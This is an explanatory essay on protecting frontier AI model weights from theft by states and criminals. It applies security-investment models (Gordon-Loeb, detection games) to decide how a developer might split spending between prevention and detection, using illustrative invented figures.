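# Spending on intrusion detection versus prevention when the theft of AI model weights may go undetected

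## Why stolen weights may never be missed, and what the money can buy

A trained AI model, like those behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mostly of numbers called *model weights*. Training adjusts billions or even trillions of these numbers until the model responds well. In an interview for SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, the security researchers Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav called the weights "a very, very long series of numbers" that represents everything the model has learned from its data. The weights are stored mostly in data centres, although Thiergart (2025) mentioned in *Security*, a talk on protecting them, that some researchers still kept copies on their laptops.

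Anyone who copies those files can run the model without its developer. That makes the weights of a *frontier* model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day, an obvious target for espionage. Such models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and a thief avoids nearly all of that cost. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, named only two other things a thief needs. One is enough computing power to run the model, at a cost RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The other is the architecture, the layout the weights fit into, which a thief might be able to infer from the weights themselves.

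Stealing model weights means copying them, so the original file stays intact and the model keeps serving customers. Advanced attackers can get in, copy the weights and leave without altering anything, as SecurityWeek pointed out, so they could misuse the weights without the developer knowing.

Criminals often reveal themselves later, because they have to sell what they took or demand money for it. A state doesn't need to do either, because it can run the model on its own machines for its own analysts, hackers and AI researchers. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, wrote that a stolen weight file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability", with no further research needed to run or adapt the model. The thief can also remove the safeguards, which are often in the weights themselves, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) noted. The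 developer cannot see any of this, because it monitors use through its own service and the stolen copy runs elsewhere. A state also has a reason to keep the theft secret. In an informal post, *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, Banerjee suggested that AI companies would tighten security after a theft, so a thief might get only one chance, though he would not have been surprised if there were many chances.

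### The course of an intrusion

A security budget can pay for both prevention and detection. *Prevention* lowers the chance that an intruder reaches and copies the weights, or slows the copying. *Detection* reveals an intrusion before, during or after the copying. Some measures do both, such as the "monitoring/blocking" of suspicious queries on RAND's list of controls.

A theft begins when an intruder gains access by tricking an employee into giving up a password, bribing an employee, tampering with a supplier's software, or exploiting a flaw in a program that the developer uses. RAND counted 38 routes that can contribute to a theft of weights, in nine groups, and strength against one group does not make up for weakness against another. Some routes are simple. The breach of the password manager LastPass started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, which the software's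 maker had patched more than two years earlier. Prevention at this stage means updating software promptly, strengthening logins, and vetting staff and suppliers. Detection at this stage can still stop the theft, because nothing has left yet, but it is difficult because a login with a stolen password looks much like a legitimate one.

Next the intruder moves from the first machine to others, collecting passwords and permissions. Prevention at this stage means giving each account only the access its owner's job requires and keeping networks separate. Detection means watching for accounts doing unusual things, or for someone opening a decoy that no honest employee has reason to open. This stage already counts toward *dwell time*, the time from an intruder's first access to the discovery of the intrusion.

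Most staff who work with a model never need to read the whole weights file, so a developer can let them use the model through an interface that makes copying hard. It can also cut the number of people with access to the weights. The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed about how far to cut. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. One forgotten copy on a poorly guarded server can defeat all of these measures. Detection becomes easier once an intruder reaches the weights, because a developer that logs every access to them has a short list to check.

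The thief next has to copy the weights and move the copy out of the owner's systems, a step called *exfiltration*. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) counted that size as one of the defender's two main advantages. The other is that a model server handles predictable kinds of data. The attacker's advantage is that customers make an enormous number of legitimate calls to the model every day, and a patient thief can try to hide in that traffic. An *egress limit*, a cap on how much data may leave a system in a given time, slows the thief further. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful, while others said they do not work and seriously harm legitimate use.

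An egress limit is prevention by the definition above, but much of its value comes from detection, because each extra day the copying takes is another day on which an alarm can help stop it. The value of detection depends on two probabilities. *Sensitivity* is the probability that a detector raises an alarm when there is an intrusion. The *stop probability* is the probability that a detected intrusion is halted before a usable copy has left. If a detector has high sensitivity but nobody reads its alarms for a month, the stop probability is near zero. The *false-alarm rate*, which is the probability of an alarm when there is no intrusion, also matters because a team that spends all week chasing false alarms has less time for a real one.

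Once the last piece of the weights has left the network, the thief can use them privately, and prevention can no longer protect that copy. Detection at this stage can't recover the weights, but what it reveals may still be very useful to the developer. The intruder could be in the network waiting for the next model, and a government that knows a rival has the weights can plan accordingly.

### Who attacks, and what each security level promises

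How hard this is depends on the attacker. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by which class each level should withstand. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused the scale two years later.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Who this includes | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
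| OC1 | one person with limited expertise, several days | up to $1,000 | hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1: likely thwarts amateur attempts |
| OC2 | one capable person, several weeks | up to $10,000 | many individual professional hackers | SL2: likely thwarts most opportunistic professionals |
| OC3 | ten experienced professionals, several months | up to $1 million | crime syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access | SL3: likely thwarts syndicates or insiders |
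| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | up to $10 million | leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: likely thwarts most standard operations by such institutions |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years | up to $1 billion | the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of these |

RAND's wording is less confident at the bottom of the table. It said that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations. For SL5, it said only that someone could plausibly make such a claim, and it added that no one could reach SL5 at the time. Some of the experts it consulted thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

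Developers stood well below that. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. This is one person's estimate, and it is old for this industry, but it fits with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that some developers commit to securing weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. Those commitments don't cover attacks by states. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, which makes such operations routine for them.

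### None reported, or none happened

The same international report found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft as of December 2025. But RAND pointed to one certain case and one arguable case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked, citing reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Both leaks became known because the model turned up online, which a spy service would avoid.

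The most prominent accusations of 2026 concern distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers, rather than the theft of weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, wrote that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. Distillation produces an imitation of the original model, whereas stolen weights would give the thief the model itself. Distillation also leaves evidence. *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba. Anthropic could count these exchanges because they ran through its own service, but a developer could not count the questions a state put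 to a stolen copy in the state's own data centre.

As of late 2026 the public record contains no confirmed theft of frontier weights by a state, but that is limited evidence that none has happened. Many national security experts told RAND's researchers that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND added that most intrusions by persistent, advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. A victim may not know of a theft or may keep it quiet, and a government may classify it; the House committees' own report has a classified annex. Members of Congress do not seem to know either. In April 2026 Senator Banks wrote to AI companies to ask whether they believed they could robustly secure their weights against Chinese attackers (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). That autumn Representative Ro Khanna asked five companies for data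 on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights, as Alper reported for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Her article refers to "few" known cases of weight theft, possibly because she counts the leaks, while the international report has none confirmed.

None of this is evidence that a theft took place. It is a reason to give the silence little weight.

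### An invented developer

To make the budget question concrete, imagine a developer with these figures, all of them invented for illustration:

- In any one year, the chance of a serious attempt by a state on its weights is 0.5.
- Without further security spending, such an attempt succeeds with a chance of 0.6.
- A theft costs $10 billion.
- A full copy of the weights takes 20 days to move out.

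If we ignore the possibility of two attempts in the same year, the probability of a theft in a given year is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. This is the *prior probability*, the developer's estimate before it looks at any evidence about what has happened in its network. The expected loss is 0.3 × $10 billion, or $3 billion a year.

A year without public news of a theft barely lowers the 0.3 probability that one occurred. If one theft in ten becomes public within the year (another invented number), the *posterior probability*, which takes the lack of news into account, is 0.27 / 0.97, or about 0.28.

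Taking twenty days to copy the weights does not make the thief conspicuous. If the file held two terabytes, the outflow would be 100 gigabytes a day, or a little over one megabyte a second, which is roughly the traffic of a few continuous video calls. An alarm on day 5 would leave the developer 15 days to act, but an alarm on day 19 would leave only one, and the security team would first have to confirm that the alarm was real.

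If spending on prevention cuts the success rate of attempts from 0.6 to 0.5, the probability of theft falls from 0.3 to 0.25 and the expected loss to $2.5 billion, saving $500 million a year. Spending on detection can achieve the same reduction. If detectors flag one in three otherwise successful intrusions and a response team stops half of those in time, they prevent a sixth of all thefts, which also lowers the probability from 0.3 to 0.25. An alarm on day 21 comes after the weights are gone, so this calculation gives it no value until someone can specify what the developer would do differently because of it.

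How much of its next security dollar should this developer spend on keeping intruders out, and how much on finding them?

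## Investment theory: how much to spend on preventing a breach

The developer needs to know whether its next security dollar is worth spending before deciding how to divide it. The usual starting point is the model Gordon and Loeb (2002) presented in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* for how much a company should spend to protect an "information set", such as a customer list or a strategic plan. Farrow (2016), in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, read that term broadly enough to include algorithms and intellectual property, a reading that would also cover model weights.

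### The model

The model starts from three numbers. The threat probability, t, is the chance of an attack during the period. The vulnerability, v, is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security. The loss, λ, is what a successful attack costs. Gordon and Loeb multiplied t by λ to get L, so the expected loss without further spending is vL. For the invented developer, t is 0.5, v is 0.6 and λ is $10 billion, which makes L $5 billion and vL $3 billion a year.

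The company chooses only how much to spend, z. Spending doesn't affect how often attackers come. It lowers their chance of success from v to S(z, v), and the model assumes three things about this function:

- S(z, 0) = 0. An asset that nobody can breach stays safe whatever the company spends.
- S(0, v) = v. Without spending, the vulnerability stays where it was.
- For v between 0 and 1, S falls as z rises, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. With enough money S gets as close to zero as the company likes, without reaching it.

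Most of the results depend on the third assumption, which implies, among other things, that even the first dollar spent on security helps. Gordon and Loeb defended this by supposing that the company already has some security staff and equipment and is only deciding how much to add.

The expected net benefit of spending z is the reduction in expected loss minus the cost:

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

This is largest where the last dollar spent saves one dollar of expected loss. The condition is −S′ × L = 1, where S′ is the rate at which S changes with spending. Each additional dollar saves more than a dollar before that point and less than a dollar after it. If even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, the company should spend nothing.

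To get actual amounts, one has to choose a shape for S. The 2002 paper worked through two families of functions, "class I" and "class II", which are easier to remember as the power family and the exponential family:

- Power family: S = v / (αz + 1)^β, with α above 0 and β at least 1
- Exponential family: S = v^(αz + 1), with α above 0

In both families, α measures how much protection a dollar buys, as does β in the power family. For example, if β = 1, α = 0.01 and z is in millions of dollars, the power family gives S = v / (1 + 0.01z). These values and the developer are invented. The first $100 million halves an attacker's chance of success, and each further dollar reduces it by less than the one before.

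| Spending on prevention ($ million) | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected loss that remains ($ million) | Spending plus remaining loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 1,500 | 1,600 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 400 | 0.12 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 448 | 0.11 | 548 | 995 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 273 | 1,273 |

The best z now satisfies 30 / (1 + 0.01z)² = 1, which gives z = 100 × (√30 − 1), or about $448 million. The remaining expected loss is about $548 million. A developer that spent $400 million or $500 million instead would be only about $5 million a year worse off, because the cost curve is quite flat near its minimum.

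At the optimal level of spending, about one attempt in nine still succeeds. If there is an attempt every two years, the developer would lose its weights about once every 18 years. By this arithmetic, better protection would cost more than the expected losses it prevented.

### Very vulnerable assets

The exponential family can lead to much odder recommendations. If α is set so that the first $100 million again halves the success chance from 0.6 to 0.3, each further $100 million halves it again. In this example, the best spending is about $438 million, nearly the same as before, but the expected loss that remains is only $144 million.

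If the starting vulnerability is 0.99 instead of 0.6 and everything else stays the same, the expected loss rises to almost $5 billion, but the best amount to spend falls to zero. In this model, spending reduces vulnerability by raising it to a higher power, which barely changes a number close to 1. The first dollar would save only about 68 cents of expected loss, and halving an attack's chance of success would cost about $5 billion.

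Gordon and Loeb had in mind secrets that can leak from many places at once. For example, if a company is trying to sell a business unit and the news is already half public, watching every employee and business contact would cost a great deal and achieve little. They concluded that managers may do better to concentrate on moderately vulnerable assets. The value of spending depends on how much it reduces the expected loss, and that reduction may be small even when the expected loss is large.

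*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, gives an example with a similar result but the opposite cause. An imaginary appliance maker keeps adding $1 million of protection as long as each addition saves at least that much. Among its databases worth $100 million, one with a 60% chance of a breach gets $4 million and one with an 80% chance gets less. The example assumes that spending works fastest where vulnerability is highest, so the most exposed database needs less money. A manager who knows only that an asset is very vulnerable therefore can't tell whether to spend little because protection is hopeless or because it is cheap.

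There isn't much evidence for either family. Willemson, in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, pointed out that when v is 1, the exponential family leaves S at 1 no matter how much the company spends, and he argued that no real threat behaves like that. He also discussed the one empirical study in that family's favour, in which Tanaka and Matsuura found that it fitted email viruses better than the power family did. They compared only those two families, though, and email viruses are very different from a state operation against one chosen target.

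### Where the 37% ceiling comes from

The best-known result of the 2002 paper is that, for both families, the best spending never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, about 37%. (The number e is roughly 2.718.)

The exponential family shows why most simply. Its S is the same as v × e^(−kz), where k depends on α and v. The company wants to minimise vL × e^(−kz) + z, and the best z is ln(kvL) / k. Let x stand for kvL, which is the number of dollars of expected loss that the first dollar saves. As a share of the expected loss, the best spending is then

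ln(x) / x

This share is zero when x is 1, because the first dollar only breaks even. It rises to a maximum of 1/e when x equals e, then falls. A company spends a large share of what it stands to lose only when protection is moderately effective, because weak protection isn't worth buying and a little very strong protection is enough.

For the power family, the largest possible share of the expected loss is (β / (β + 1))^(β + 1), which is 25% when β is 1 and rises towards 37% as β grows. The invented developer's ceiling is $3 billion / e, or about $1.1 billion. Its best spending is $448 million, or 15% of the expected loss.

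### Breaking the ceiling

Gordon and Loeb proved the 37% ceiling only for their two families of functions and left open whether it held for every function that met their assumptions. Kjell Hausken found the first counterexamples in 2006, when he tried several other curves, including an S-shaped one on which spending achieves little at first, then a lot, then little again. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) summarizes his results as showing that the best spending on such curves can exceed 37% and can jump when vulnerability changes a little.

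Hausken's S-shaped curve violates the assumption of steadily diminishing returns, so Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, looked for a counterexample that satisfied the model's original assumptions. His curve is S = v × (1 − z/b)^k, where b is the price of complete security. Those assumptions don't let S reach zero at any price, but he showed that one can adjust the tail of the curve to comply without moving the optimum. With k just above 2, the best spending is close to 50% of the expected loss. With k close to 1, it is close to 100%, but this requires dropping the condition that the second derivative be continuous, which he saw no reason to keep.

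Suppose complete security would cost the invented developer $3 billion and k is 2. The best amount to spend is then $1.5 billion, well over the $1.1 billion ceiling. Spending that much cuts the expected loss from $3 billion to $750 million.

The curves for which the ceiling holds differ from Willemson's in the *percentage* of the remaining risk that each additional dollar removes. In the two original families, that percentage stays level or falls as spending grows, while on Willemson's curve it rises. A curve on which the percentage never rises is called log-convex, because its logarithm is a convex function. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) credits Baryshnikov, in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule* (2012), and Marc Lelarge with independently proving that log-convexity guarantees the ceiling.

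To derive this result, let s be the chance that an attack still succeeds at the best z. The last dollar spent there reduces the expected loss by one dollar, so it lowers the chance of success by 1/L, which is a fraction 1/(sL) of s. If S is log-convex, every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction of the chance that remained, so v must be at least s × e^(z/(sL)). With r = z/(sL), the share z/(vL) is then at most r × e^(−r), which never exceeds 1/e.

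The argument shows only that log-convexity is sufficient for the 37% result, not that it is necessary, as Krutilla and colleagues claim. If complete security in the last example cost $300 million instead of $3 billion, the curve would not be log-convex, yet the developer should spend $285 million, far below the ceiling.

### Spending that works only above a threshold

There is good reason to doubt that protection against a state obeys the log-convexity condition. A well-staffed team that finds eight of RAND's nine groups of attack routes closed will use the ninth. Spending therefore barely lowers the team's chance of success until it closes the last group, which lowers that chance a great deal.

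Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first $800 million makes no difference to a state team and that every dollar after that has the effect shown in the table. The developer should then spend $800 million plus $448 million, or about $1.25 billion, which is over the ceiling. Spending only part of the first $800 million would be the worst choice, because a developer that stopped at $500 million would still face the full expected loss of $3 billion.

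Raising the threshold further increases the best amount to spend until the threshold reaches about $2 billion. Just below that point, the developer should spend about $2.45 billion. Just above it, the developer should spend nothing, because the programme would cost more than the expected loss it removes. Gordon and Loeb noted the same effect in a footnote on fixed costs, which raise the best spending as a share of the expected loss until they are so large that no investment is worthwhile. Engineers who disagreed only about whether the threshold was $1.9 billion or $2.1 billion would therefore recommend very different budgets.

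A sharp threshold like this is an extreme case. Closing one route may force the attackers onto a slower or riskier one, and a team with a year and $10 million might run out of time or money. Spending below the threshold is also useful if it keeps out criminals and ordinary insiders, whom this example omits because the model has only one threat. But RAND's levels suggest a steplike pattern, since a system that stops crime syndicates may do little against a leading intelligence agency.

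Some attackers may be unstoppable at any price, as several of RAND's experts believed the most capable states to be. If so, the best amount to spend on prevention is lower. For example, if attacks that can't be stopped accounted for 0.2 of the developer's 0.6 vulnerability, and the remaining 0.4 responded to spending as in the table, the best amount would fall from $448 million to $347 million, leaving an expected loss of about $1.45 billion. Gordon and Loeb checked that their ceiling still holds in such cases.

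### Later versions of the model

The 2002 model assumes that all spending happens in one period and that the security it buys lasts only for that period. Krutilla and colleagues treated security as an asset that the company builds up and maintains as it depreciates. If the invented developer's security assets lose 20% of their value a year and its cost of capital is 5%, it should build up about $1 billion of them and then spend about $200 million a year on replacement. The remaining expected loss would be about $274 million a year, half the amount in the one-period model. Security might depreciate faster against states, since a capable attacker studies the defences, and faster depreciation would bring the result closer to that of the one-period model.

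Ebel and Mitra also let the attacker choose how many attempts to make. Each attempt has the same chance s of success, so the chance that at least one of y attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)^y. At the invented developer's optimal spending, each attempt has an 11% chance of success, so five independent attempts have a 44% chance of succeeding at least once. Ebel and Mitra found that a defender who anticipates the attacker's choice should in general spend substantially more than the original model recommends, and that optimal spending jumps at certain levels of vulnerability.

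In their model, a defender can also make an attack so unlikely to succeed that the attacker doesn't try. That looks too expensive here. If the weights were worth $1 billion to a state and an operation cost $10 million, the top of RAND's range for a leading state-sponsored group, an attempt would pay whenever its chance of success was above 1%. The developer would have to spend $5.9 billion, almost twice its expected loss, to lower that chance from 60% to 1% on the curve in the table.

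Attacks also come in bursts, for example after somebody publishes a new software flaw. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) models this with a Hawkes process, in which each attack makes further attacks more likely for a while. In the paper's standard case, a company faces about 60 attacks a year and loses $10,000 on average from each one that succeeds. The company adjusts its spending continuously, raising it when attacks arrive. The paper reports significant gains over budgets that ignore the bursts.

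But the company in that model sees every attack as it happens, including the successful ones. A developer with an undetected intruder in its network would think it was in a calm period and, following the rule, would spend less than if it knew about the attack. The test case also involves many small losses, which is very different from a single loss of $10 billion.

According to Maryland Smith Research's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), the researchers who proposed the ceiling still defend it as a guide. With their colleague Lei Zhou, they recommend that organisations generally spend no more than 37% of the expected loss. Their framework addresses eight difficulties, including extreme uncertainty about the probability of a breach, losses that are hard to quantify, and unseen savings from attacks that fail. To handle changing conditions,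 they recommend updating the model's inputs as information comes in. That is sensible for a retailer that learns of most of its breaches, but a developer that never discovers a theft cannot use it to update the inputs.

### What the model leaves out

The model has only one kind of spending, which is its most obvious gap for this developer. Gordon and Loeb mentioned intrusion detection systems alongside firewalls and antivirus software, but a dollar spent on any of them enters the formula in the same way, by lowering the chance of a breach. The model doesn't include an alarm that might come on day 5 or day 19, or anything else after a breach except the loss. The developer therefore can't use it to decide how much to budget separately for detection. The loss λ also excludes harm to anyone outside the company.

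The size of that loss is also a problem for the model, because the 2002 paper assumed a risk-neutral company, one that treats a certain loss of $3 billion and a 30% chance of losing $10 billion as equally bad. The paper describes this assumption as unrealistic for catastrophic losses and says the model is not intended for national assets. Weights that a foreign intelligence service wants may well be national assets. A company that fears ruin should spend more than the formula gives, by an amount that depends on how strong that fear is.

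The model also takes for granted that the company knows t, v, λ and the shape of S. Gordon and Loeb admitted that no simple procedure exists for determining the first two and that estimating very large losses is hard. For the invented developer, small changes in these numbers don't matter much, but large ones do:

| What changes (all else as in the worked example) | Best spending ($ million) |
|---|---|
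| Nothing | 448 |
| Chance of an attempt is 0.1 a year | 145 |
| Chance of an attempt is 1 | 675 |
| A theft costs $100 billion | 1,632 |
| A dollar buys a tenth as much protection (α = 0.001) | 732 |
| A dollar buys a hundredth as much (α = 0.0001) | 0 |

An ordinary company can narrow this range by comparing its breach counts in years when it spent more and years when it spent less. If thefts by states leave no visible loss, the developer could count zero breaches whether one attempt in nine succeeds or nearly all do.

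## Investment theory: dividing the budget between prevention and detection

Detection can reduce thefts by letting the developer stop an intruder before a usable copy has left, and by deterring attackers who fear setting off an alarm. Gordon and Loeb's model includes neither effect, but several later models treat detection separately from prevention. Their results depend heavily on how much the attacker loses if discovered.

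### Deterrence by detection

Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2002), in *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security*, modelled a game between a company and the users of its system, some of whom are dishonest. Dishonest users decide whether to hack, and the company decides which users to investigate. Each investigation costs money. If the company catches a hacker, it recovers part of the damage and the hacker pays a penalty. The company can also buy an intrusion detection system, which raises an alarm when a user's activity looks suspicious. The alarms help the company choose whom to investigate, but the system misses some hackers and flags some honest users.

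If the company investigated everyone, hacking usually wouldn't be worthwhile and the investigations would find nothing. If it investigated nobody, every dishonest user would hack. The company typically ends up investigating just often enough that hacking breaks even, while users hack just often enough that investigating does too.

The same three researchers returned to this game in *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (2005). They found that a detection system benefits the company only if its sensitivity exceeds a critical value, which depends on what the hacker stands to gain and lose. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu (2007), in *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies*, put the condition simply:

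sensitivity ≥ hacker's benefit / hacker's penalty

In that paper's numerical example, a hacker gains 8 from a break-in and pays a penalty of 10 if the company detects it, so the critical sensitivity is 0.8. An investigation costs the company 2 and saves it 50 if it finds an intrusion. The paper's formulas then give these results for a detector at the critical value and for a weaker one:

| Detector | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Share of users who hack |
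|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.0% |
| Too weak | 0.6 | 0.36 | 6.3% |
| At the critical value | 0.8 | 0.64 | 3.2% |

(A false-alarm rate of 64% would overwhelm a real security team, but investigations are cheap in this example.)

The weak detector increases hacking because users who set off no alarm look safer than before. Investigating them is then worth the money only if hacking becomes more common, so hackers can increase their activity up to that point. The company catches 80% of hackers in all three rows, which is why the 2005 paper attributes the positive value of a detection system to deterrence rather than to better detection.

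These results depend on the penalty. In the 2002 game, it consists of prosecution and social humiliation, plus an amount that grows with the damage. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu cautioned that a detection system may be worth less than they calculated if penalties are hard to enforce. Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Mishra (2002), in *Optimal Design of Information Technology Security Architecture*, likewise wrote that the value of every layer of security depends critically on the legal framework.

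### Can discovery deter a state?

An intelligence officer working from their own country has little reason to fear a foreign court. If the penalty is smaller than the benefit, the critical sensitivity is above 1, which no detector can reach. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu excluded this case by assumption, but the 2002 game includes it, and there the attacker always attacks, with or without a detector.

A detector can't backfire against such an attacker, because there is no deterrence to lose. The detector reduces the company's losses if its alarms change whom the company investigates and the investigations recover enough of the damage to cover their cost. If investigations recover nothing, the company never investigates and the detector is worthless. For model weights, how much the developer can recover depends on the stop probability, because the developer can't get a copy back once the thief has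 it.

But a state that no court can punish may still have something to lose. *Optimal Security Investments in a Prevention and Detection Game* (Barreto, Cardenas and Bensoussan, 2017) models an attacker who, if detected, loses only access. Barreto explains on his project page, *management cyber risks*, that the defender in this work cannot penalise attackers because many remain anonymous or out of reach of prosecution.

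In this game, the system is either secure or vulnerable in each period. While it is secure, the attacker can pay to search for a flaw, and prevention lowers the chance of finding one. While it is vulnerable, the attacker can exploit the flaw for profit, and detection raises the chance that the defender notices and makes the system secure again, so that the attacker has to search for another flaw.

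Suppose the attacker makes a profit g in each period inside, the chance of detection per period is p, and a profit one period later is worth a fraction b of the same profit now. A successful break-in is then worth

g / (1 − b(1 − p))

With a discount factor b of 0.95, chosen for illustration, a break-in that is never detected is worth 20 periods of profit to the attacker. If the defender has a 25% chance of detecting it each period, it is worth only about 3.5 periods of profit. The attacker searches for a flaw only if this value, discounted by one period and multiplied by the chance of finding a flaw, exceeds the cost of searching. Detection can therefore deter an attacker from searching, even without any penalty, by making access short-lived. Neither prevention nor detection deters an attacker from using a flaw it already has, as long as using it is profitable, which is a serious limitation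 against an intelligence agency with a stock of unused flaws.

Barreto and colleagues concluded that detection alone can prevent attacks on systems that offer attackers little profit, and that prevention matters more for critical systems. They recommended that defenders with small budgets put detection first. A defender who can't tell whether the system is compromised tends to spend only on detection, or to buy as much prevention as possible if prevention is cheap or losses are high.

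The advice to put detection first makes sense in the game because losses continue for as long as the attacker stays inside. Let d be the chance per period that the attacker finds a way in, and p the chance per period that the defender detects and ends a break-in. In the long run, the system is compromised for a share d / (d + p) of the time. When p is zero, that share is 1 for any d above zero, because prevention only delays a break-in that then never ends.

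The loss of model weights is different because most of it happens once. If an intruder finishes copying the hypothetical developer's weights in 20 days, evicting the intruder on day 21 protects only the next model. The advice to start with detection therefore doesn't apply to weight theft.

Losing access also seems unlikely to deter a state. Suppose again that an operation costs $10 million, that the weights are worth $1 billion to the state, and that an attempt succeeds 11% of the time, as it does after the $448 million of prevention in the previous section. The state's expected profit per attempt is about $100 million. If the developer eventually discovers half of all attempts, each discovery would have to cost the state about $200 million to deter it. Replacing a lost foothold takes about nine attempts, or roughly $90 million. The remaining $110 million would have to come from exposed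 hacking tools, sanctions or retaliation. All these numbers except RAND's $10 million are invented, but the example shows why a developer shouldn't count on deterrence when it sets its budget.

### Working out the split

Without deterrence, detection is valuable only for the thefts it stops. Let x be the invented developer's yearly spending on prevention and y its spending on detection, both in millions of dollars. Prevention works as in the previous section, so the expected loss falls to 3000/(1 + 0.01x). For detection, suppose the sensitivity follows another invented curve, y/(y + 100), so $100 million buys detectors that flag half of the intrusions that get past prevention, and $300 million buys detectors that flag three-quarters.

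If s is the stop probability, detection prevents a share s·y/(y + 100) of the remaining thefts. The developer should choose x and y to minimise

3000/(1 + 0.01x) × (1 − s·y/(y + 100)) + x + y

As before, an alarm that comes after the copy has left counts for nothing.

The first million dollars spent on detection removes about s percent of the remaining expected loss. The first million spent on prevention removes about 1%, but this percentage falls as spending grows. After x million dollars of prevention, the next million removes about 1/(1 + 0.01x) percent. At the prevention-only optimum of $448 million, another million removes only 0.18% of the remaining $548 million in expected loss. That is $1 million, so the spending just breaks even. At that point, the first dollar of detection reduces the loss by more than another dollar of prevention only if s is above 0.18.

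If s is higher, the developer should move some money from prevention to detection and adjust both amounts until the last dollar spent on each saves exactly one dollar. The two conditions are

(1 + 0.01x)² = 30 × (1 − s·y/(y + 100))

(y + 100)² = 300,000 × s / (1 + 0.01x)

Solving them together gives these amounts, in millions of dollars:

| Stop probability | Prevention | Detection | Expected loss that remains | Spending plus remaining loss |
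|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 or less | 448 | 0 | 548 | 995 |
| 0.3 | 428 | 31 | 528 | 987 |
| 0.5 | 385 | 76 | 485 | 946 |
| 0.7 | 330 | 121 | 430 | 881 |
| 0.9 | 258 | 175 | 358 | 791 |

The total security budget stays between $433 million and $461 million in every row, but detection's share of it rises from 16% when s is 0.5 to 40% when s is 0.9. Prevention still gets the larger share at 0.9 because, with these curves, the two are equally effective only if the developer stops every intrusion it detects. If s were 1, the developer would spend about $211 million on each.

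A developer that ignored detection would be worse off by about $50 million a year if s were 0.5, and by about $204 million a year if s were 0.9. Managers may be prone to this mistake. In the pilot study *Investment in Information Security Measures*, Safi and Browne used economic games and found that people preferred to invest in prevention even when detection and response offered the same return. A pilot study can't establish how common this bias is among people who run security budgets.

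A tight budget also favours prevention in this model. With s at 0.5, the first $100 million should all go to prevention, because each of those dollars removes more risk than the first dollar of detection would. A developer with $200 million should spend about $176 million on prevention and $24 million on detection. Barreto and colleagues recommended the opposite for small budgets. The recommendations differ because in this model a single undetected visit causes the whole loss.

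The split shifts towards detection if prevention works badly. If a dollar of prevention buys only a tenth as much protection, which may be closer to the truth against a leading intelligence agency, the first dollar of detection is worth spending once s exceeds about 0.06. With s at 0.5, the best split is about $399 million and $227 million. But an attacker who can get past prevention is probably also harder to detect and stop, so the developer can't assume that s or the sensitivity curve would stay the same.

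Even a little deterrence would make detection much more valuable. If spending the $76 million in the middle row also deterred one attempt in ten, the expected loss would fall by a further $48 million, about as much as the developer gained from adding detection without any deterrence.

### When prevention replaces detection and when it helps

In the two-part model, prevention and detection are substitutes, meaning that more of one makes the other less valuable. Prevention leaves fewer intrusions to catch. With no spending on prevention, the first dollar of detection pays for itself at any stop probability above about 0.03. That threshold rises to 0.18 after $448 million of prevention and to 0.37 after $1 billion. In the 2002 game by Cavusoglu and colleagues, a tighter firewall (a filter on outside traffic) or more honest staff can likewise reduce the need for a detection system.

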